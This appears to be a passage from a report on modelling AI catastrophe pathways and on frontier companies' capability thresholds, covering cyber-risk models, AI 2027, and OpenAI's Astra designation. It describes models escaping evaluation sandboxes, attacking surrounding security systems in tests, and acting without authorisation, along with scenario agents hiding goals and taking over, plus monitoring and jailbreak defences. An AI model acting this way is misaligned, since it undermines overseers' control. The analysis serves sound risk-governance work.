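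A Bayesian network represents the links between steps explicitly. Each variable is a node with a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge whether an AI model has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level.

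In a made-up example, an attack has two stages and the attacker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled attacker has an 80% chance of success at each stage, and an unskilled one has a 20% chance. On average, each stage succeeds half the time, so treating the stages as independent gives a 25% chance of completing both. A network with arrows from skill to both stages gives 34% (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²). If a defender then sees the first stage succeed, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that the second stage will succeed rises from 50% to 68%.

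To build a Bayesian network, researchers break a threshold into variables, decide which ones influence which, and fill in the probabilities from test results, incident records and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, so that real data gradually outweigh it. The number of probabilities needed for a yes-or-no variable doubles with each yes-or-no variable that directly influences it, from 32 with five influences to 1,024 with ten. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

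The inputs can also be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies' reports, a major source of baseline figures, may overstate some threats because fear of them sells products. Someone also has to keep revising the network's structure, not just its numbers, or it will describe a threat that no longer exists.

| | Flowcharts | Adapted risk assessment | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
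| Main example | Chin | Wisakanto and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
| Starting point | Six commonly discussed risks | A list of the system's aspects | A risk threshold |
| Estimates | None | Broad bands | Probability distributions |
| Links between steps | Arrows only | Traced in both directions | Conditional probabilities |
| Main weakness | One example per risk | Wide ranges, much judgement | Needs data and constant upkeep |

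A flowchart may be enough for a safety team looking for an unguarded step, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a release would need something closer to the network.

### A cyber model in detail

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to quantify AI pathways. It estimates uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what attackers could do without it, in nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs through ransomware attacks on companies to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states.

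In outline, the model multiplies four factors for each scenario:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers found the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Impact. They chose the tactics that mattered in each scenario and assumed that each one either works or fails, and that an attacker must succeed at all of them.

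Murray and colleagues chose to model attacks in less detail than they could have. Security engineers often draw attack trees, which show every route into a particular network. The team decided that these "capture the wrong level of abstraction" for their purpose, because one network can't represent all the others, data about specific networks are sparse, and no panel of experts could estimate so many numbers. They split tactics into individual techniques only where this would improve the estimates. For attacks by states, whose methods are often unknown or highly varied, they tended to stay at the level of tactics to avoid adding speculative detail.

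The team first used historical data to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, and had an expert review each scenario. To measure AI ability, they chose two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor in one scenario would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts answered once, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and answered again. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to give a spread of possible damages.

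In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimate rose substantially further if AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. Across the scenarios, none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with three tactics (Execution, Impact and Initial Access), though the size of the effect varied widely within each.

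The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans' and had less uncertainty, especially at high levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

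The team only included scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven-out-of-nine result doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. It also assumed that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using an openly released model. This assumption raises the estimates, while leaving some routes out of the model lowers the total. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger, so the total is not clearly a lower or an upper bound.

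Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although several scenarios depend on it. Once an AI can solve all the benchmark tasks, the risk model can't register further improvement. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues argues that as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see, data about attacks made without it will disappear, leaving estimates of uplift without a baseline.

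### AI 2027 and its early predictions

A written scenario can be more detailed than any of these models because it can give a date for each step. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 its agents are better programmers than any human, and later that year they are better AI researchers too. By then they have also acquired goals the company did not intend. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems wipe out humanity around 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds systems it can control.

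In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as they had predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

- **Came true.** The scenario described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable assistants, while more specialised coding agents were starting to change programmers' work. This was about right.
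- **Came late.** It expected agents to score 65% by the middle of the year on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed that mark in November.
- **Was wrong for 2025.** It expected 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. At the end of the year the best models scored about 81%.

If progress continued at 65% of the expected pace, the superhuman programmers predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late, in early 2028. But in the scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so a small early delay could grow, or disappear if this feedback is stronger than the scenario assumes.

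The authors also did not regard 2027 as a firm forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when the scenario came out. A writer limited to one storyline may sensibly pick the most likely year, even if the event is more likely than not to happen later. If it does happen later, readers who treat the title as a prediction will count that as a failure, although the authors thought it quite probable.

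The grading is a better test than any of the abstract arguments has had, although the authors graded their own predictions. But it mostly covers the easy predictions, those for 2025, which extended trends that were already visible, such as rising benchmark scores. The catastrophe depends on later steps, in which agents acquire the wrong goals, hide them and keep enough influence over their successors to act on them. A scenario could be right about benchmark scores and wrong about these later steps. It could also get the dates wrong by years but the order of the steps right, and the order would matter more for deciding where to put a safeguard.

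### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and work out why. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, applied this method to terrorism. It looks at how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major such attack may happen.

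None of the nine predictions could be marked right or wrong by early December 2026. They concern how the first major AI-enabled attack will happen, so they can't be judged until there is one, whereas a prediction that an attack will happen by a certain date fails if the date passes without one. Even after an attack, people will have to agree that it was major and that AI enabled it. The second could be hard to settle, since it is often unclear how much AI contributed to an incident. Commonly used databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

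Researchers can already check some of the background, including whether terrorists use AI and whether the main models would help them. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports interviews with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her they had begun using AI years earlier. She also cites a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

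This supports the general worry but doesn't confirm any prediction about a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The plans included bombings, and Boko Haram used AI in combat and everyday operations. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give such conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN weapons, and hire terrorism experts to do so. If the article is right, the first major AI-enabled attack may fall outside the pre-mortem's categories and leave its nine predictions untested.

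### What concreteness is good for

Writing out the steps forces people to notice the ones they can't fill in. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) counts the insights gained while building a risk model as a benefit in themselves. For the cyber model, a search through more than 20 benchmarks for one to match each step found nothing suitable for social engineering. A general statement that AI helps hackers would not have revealed that gap.

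A pathway can also help people choose between safeguards even when its overall estimate is poor. Two models might disagree tenfold about annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues suggest in their workshop paper that this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. They recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and using the disagreements to identify which assumptions matter most. But the experts worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep even its existing models up to date.

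Rankings of safeguards are more reliable for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because determined attackers adapt. Most current models show one typical attack against defenders who don't change their defences. If a company blocks the step that looks most important, attackers may switch to a route that the model omits, so even a good ranking is useful only for a limited time.

A concrete model's most distinctive advantage is that it can be shown to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues propose several tests for their networks, including whether the model covers all the important variables and whether its results agree with those of security exercises. The hardest test is to give the model only the data available before an incident and check whether it would have predicted the incident. They suggest trying this with two AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. Such a test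 would be more valuable than agreement among experts. But historical records often omit which tools or AI abilities were involved in an incident, and sources differ widely on how much damage it did.

### Missing routes and false precision

The main objection to detailed models is that they omit routes nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, because nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They also describe what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

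The cyber model is open to both criticisms. By design, it favours kinds of attack that were common in the past and excludes those judged unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. These were sensible ways to narrow the model to nine scenarios, and they made it possible to use real data. But AI is a threat partly because it may let people do things they couldn't do before. The model allows for some of this by pairing scenarios with smaller and larger targets, to test whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger targets.

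Modellers reply that they can search for missing routes systematically. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process for generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, which they combine with quantitative analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues use their list of system aspects for a similar purpose and advise leaving a generous margin for unforeseen risks. Both approaches should find more routes than experts listing them from memory. Neither can show that the list of routes is complete, so a detailed model is much better evidence that a particular danger exists than that a system is safe.

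The second objection is that numerical estimates look more certain than they are. In the cyber study, for example, the language models' uncertainty ranges were narrowest, relative to the human experts', for the most capable AI systems, which the experts were least sure about. Replacing the experts with language models to save money would therefore narrow the range without adding any knowledge. Asking AI models to estimate the danger from AI models is also somewhat circular, particularly if future models have information about what the estimates are for.

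Murray and colleagues defend quantification by arguing that publishing specific figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "high risk". Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison shows that people can make useful estimates without a long record of similar events, but estimates of AI risk could still be inaccurate. Insurers know what it costs to replace a bombed building, while the losses from an AI catastrophe are harder to price.

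Some decisions may not need an estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They would like the same for AI, but accept that nobody can give such guarantees for current models because their workings are too opaque. Until that changes, decisions about AI will have to rely partly on rough probabilities where other fields use firm guarantees.

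### Vivid scenarios and likely ones

A detailed story is easier to imagine than a general claim, so people may think it is more likely. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that, in its own field, speculative worst cases often shape the threats people anticipate from terrorists with AI more than demonstrated use does. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

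This is consistent with Juelich's finding that Boko Haram has been using AI for years. A chatbot is cheap and accessible, so by the Combating Terrorism Center's reasoning we should expect terrorists to adopt it, and to use it mainly for the kinds of attack they already know how to carry out. The first harm from a new technology need not be the most spectacular one it makes possible. AI companies have put much of their effort into guarding against CBRN weapons, and the potential death toll is a good reason for that, but it is little guide to which attack will come first.

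Modellers can best guard against vivid stories by separating likelihood from severity. Murray and colleagues did this by combining lists of attackers, targets and methods before choosing scenarios, so a dull but common crime was as likely to be considered as a dramatic one. Written scenarios have no such check unless the writers add one. *AI 2027* would be easier to judge if it gave the probability of each chapter given the earlier ones, as Carlsmith did for his premises. Readers could then see how confident the writers were in the 2025 trend lines and how confident they were in the takeover.

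## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies release new models every few months and rarely have time to analyze every route to a disaster first, so most of them rely on capability thresholds, which are simpler. A company picks an ability that would make some severe harm much easier, sets a level of that ability in advance, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. The threshold turns a threat model based on a generic capability into a rule about when to act.

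### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can describe a causal pathway from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The capability must be measurable with tests. People must not have been able to cause the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

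The company then sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Next, testers estimate each covered model's capabilities with automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts, check whether those scores reflect the model's actual capabilities. To find out what a determined criminal could do with the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

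A group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Company leaders make the decision, which the test scores inform but do not determine, and a board committee oversees them. If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI plans separate safeguards against a malicious user who exploits the model and against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. Refusals and account monitoring help against the malicious user. For the misaligned model, the company might show that people would detect a harmful action in time, or that the model lacks the access to carry it out.

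Other companies' frameworks have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared features, including commitments to avoid underestimating a model's abilities in tests and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Companies and governments also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal trigger. But compute is only loosely related to danger, since two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in hacking skill, and better methods allow later models to be more capable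 with less compute.

A risk threshold directly limits how much risk is acceptable. A company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

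Suppose a pathway model estimated that an AI able to solve moderately hard hacking tasks would add half a percentage point to that yearly chance, and one able to solve the hardest tasks would add two points. A company with a risk threshold of one point would set its capability threshold somewhere between those two levels. It could then give a reason for the capability threshold and move it in response to new evidence about damage. Without a risk threshold, a company can only argue that its capability threshold seems about right.

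OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It depends on the compute thresholds in the law and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on compute, so the two documents can differ in which models and dangers they cover.

### The thresholds at three companies

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

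| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon; or replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale (nuclear and radiological weapons included) |
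| Hacking | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Fully automates a research team's work; or AI use substantially accelerates progress |
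| Misaligned AI | Systems with extensive access and some capacity for subterfuge could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | No threshold; related abilities are under research | Reasons and acts stealthily enough that it might undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since April 2025 | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

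None of the four rows in Anthropic's table is for hacking, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for it. An Anthropic model that could break into well-defended systems would not cross a threshold for that reason alone. Anthropic explains in the policy that it concentrates on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and covers other risks in other documents, such as its rules for users. Readers therefore can't infer from the policy how much hacking skill would lead the company to restrict a model.

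Anthropic's row on misaligned AI is unusual because it depends on how systems are used as well as what they can do. It applies only to capable systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as an agent working on its own successor, which is why Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold". The row covers means and opportunity. Motive comes in afterwards, when the company has to argue that its systems won't carry out the sabotage they are capable of.

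Many of the definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which Murray and colleagues criticised for making predictions hard to refute. Google DeepMind's definitions come closest to risk thresholds because they refer to expected harm, but the framework doesn't give a number of deaths or dollars for each one. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say how large an increase in the chance of that harm counts as meaningful.

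Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are test results meant to warn that a model is approaching a critical capability level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three companies, notes that after an alert, Google DeepMind's governance bodies review and approve a response plan. An early alert is useful because safeguards take time to build, but one that comes too early would take staff time for models that are still far from dangerous.

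### Ambiguous results in biology

Anthropic's original safety policy of 2023 committed the company to introducing a particular set of safeguards if a model could do a certain thing. In a February post about rewriting the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

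Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because someone who can answer questions about biology may still be unable to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that a more capable model is usually available by the time they finish.

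Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This was sensible, since underestimating the risk of a biological weapon could be far worse than inconveniencing some users. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, and that is harder to do with uncertain evidence.

By October 2024, Anthropic had already stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early, and the best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a rule that called for a sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold, because the science of testing couldn't justify a precise figure.

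These changes make the policy more realistic but harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone can check whether a model exceeded a published score, but it is much harder to show that a company was wrong to find an argument convincing. The 2026 version also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

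### OpenAI designates Astra as Critical

The result for hacking was clearer. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026, and announced that month, that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to pose such a risk under the framework.

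Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

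Testers can judge a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help make biological weapons, because they can safely let it attack real software on their own computers. No equivalent test is safe for a biological weapon, so tests in biology measure knowledge or separate laboratory skills. The decision about Astra still required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and the expert assessment that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

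Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited its most advanced hacking abilities at first to a small group of testers, and trained the model to refuse more requests. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It accepted that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by security defenders.

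It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for longer, then restarted one on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. Compliance depends on whether the controls that staff wrote during those weeks met the Critical standard.

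OpenAI had left that standard unspecified in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. In mid-August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, the company still described the update as future work. Anthropic had also left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, and it rewrote its policy before its models reached them. Both companies found it easier to describe a dangerous ability in advance than to work out how to make a model with that ability safe.

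### Anthropic's research-automation threshold

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to define. Anthropic includes one in its policy because faster research could bring on every other danger sooner. The threshold can be met in two ways:

- Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
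- The company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double" here means making two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled if the 81-fold improvement arrives in one year. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on things such as the computing power available for experiments.

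Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that a constant trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. It acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to make measurable.

Even a measured speed-up might not show whether the threshold had been met. If an outside evaluator found that models were improving twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, that would look close to the doubling in the policy. But the threshold concerns AI capabilities overall, and models might be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score.

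Because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met before the pace had doubled. This gives the company time to prepare, which matters when the danger is acceleration itself, but outsiders can check a measured rate of progress much more easily than a company's expectations.

When a model meets the threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, meeting the threshold mainly leads to more security research, more complete records of AI development and more outside review. If the company omits important information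 from the public version of a report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full text.

The three companies' research thresholds would be met at different times. Anthropic's would probably be met if automation made progress three times as fast. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a measured speed-up of about five times relative to 2024, sustained for several months, but a superhuman AI researcher would also meet it, even before any such speed-up appeared. Google DeepMind's threshold gives a doubling of the pace of progress relative to 2020–2024 as an example. A statement that a company has or hasn't crossed its research threshold therefore means little without the definition and the baseline.

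### What thresholds leave out

A capability threshold treats two equally skilled models alike, even if one of them breaks rules far more often. OpenAI's own tests show that this can be misleading. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and added a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests that simulated the original evaluation. Astra never did, although it was the more dangerous model by the capability thresholds.

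Astra's perfect result warrants some caution because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about. Propensity can also change quickly between versions. On 28 September OpenAI delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), this version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The problem was how the model used its abilities, so a test of hacking skill alone would not have given OpenAI a reason to delay it.

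Thresholds also work badly for harm during training and testing. A company has to run a model to find out what it can do, so the model may first be able to do damage during the test itself. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on major training runs, and did not cover every run that involved tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

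The 2025 framework had already described much of this danger. Its entry for High cybersecurity ability said that a model able to work autonomously for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted programs) and monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. The entry called for safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment". The threat model therefore covered the behaviour and came close to covering the setting. But the safeguards were aimed at staff using models for their work, and an evaluation doesn't clearly fit that description.

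*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published in April 2025, had welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but found the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. It also objected that the framework didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and so committed the company to very little. The break-in supports the first criticism, although the critique was about the framework's wording and did not predict such an event.

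Ordinary internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. They appeared during limited internal use of a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. A test that lasts an hour may not show what a model will try after a day without success. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

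Finally, thresholds cover only the domains a company lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and it now handles political manipulation through its product rules. Its requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible makes it difficult to include damage that builds up slowly. Conventional terrorism, which Juelich and the Breaking Defense article describe as an urgent danger, has no threshold of its own at any of the three companies.

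Anthropic and OpenAI both gave autonomy less weight in their frameworks before the incidents of 2026. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. In 2025 OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list for further research, because the threat models for them weren't mature enough. Both decisions were reasonable given how limited agents were at the time. But agents began to cause trouble before the companies had worked out a detailed pathway to harm, which shows the risk of waiting for one.

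### OpenAI's changes after August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework was no longer enough. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described three protections that apply throughout training: monitoring a model's behaviour, training it to behave as intended, and limiting what it can access. None of these requires knowing exactly which dangerous ability a model has acquired.

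OpenAI had already begun to isolate risky work from the internet and to require monitoring of all training and tests that used tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the matter is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model. OpenAI still uses capability to decide which models to monitor, but it now applies the threshold before release and to every model that meets it.

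OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI called this an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Under a capability threshold, work continues until a test reveals danger. A safety case reverses this burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the work is safe enough to continue.

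OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is a large improvement on relying on staff to respond to an alert, but it doesn't include the time before a person or system gives the instruction.

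These documents describe practices and principles, and none is a revised *Preparedness Framework*. On 30 November OpenAI also proposed that all leading developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. It did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

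Perplexity is a more abstract measure than hacking skill. Like compute, it could apply to every developer's models and wouldn't require anyone to list dangerous abilities in advance. But a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can make a weapon or tends to ignore its instructions. It could be useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely, with other tests informing what to do next.

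### Real safeguards and low ratings

The best defence of capability thresholds is that they led companies to build safeguards. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. In May 2025 it activated these and other protections under its standard for chemical and biological weapons, and found them affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The same ideas later influenced laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice.

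Anthropic is assessing its own policy here and might have built some of these protections anyway. Events at OpenAI are stronger evidence that thresholds can change what a company does. Once staff decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical, they extended monitoring to all of its tool use, and the strictest security rules then applied to work with the model. The break-in led to some of the other changes that summer, so the threshold doesn't explain all of them.

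Outside assessors have rated the frameworks poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

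Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting such a limit before choosing capability thresholds. Murray also led the work on the quantitative cyber model, so it isn't surprising that the criteria favour numerical risk limits. A reader who doubts that such numbers can be reliable would give some companies higher marks.

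The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's changes after the break-in. They measure what companies have written, which can differ from what the companies do. OpenAI's framework would deserve credit for warning in 2025 that a model might escape its sandbox, even though the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped the following year.

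## Trials and misuse cases that test whether capability becomes harm

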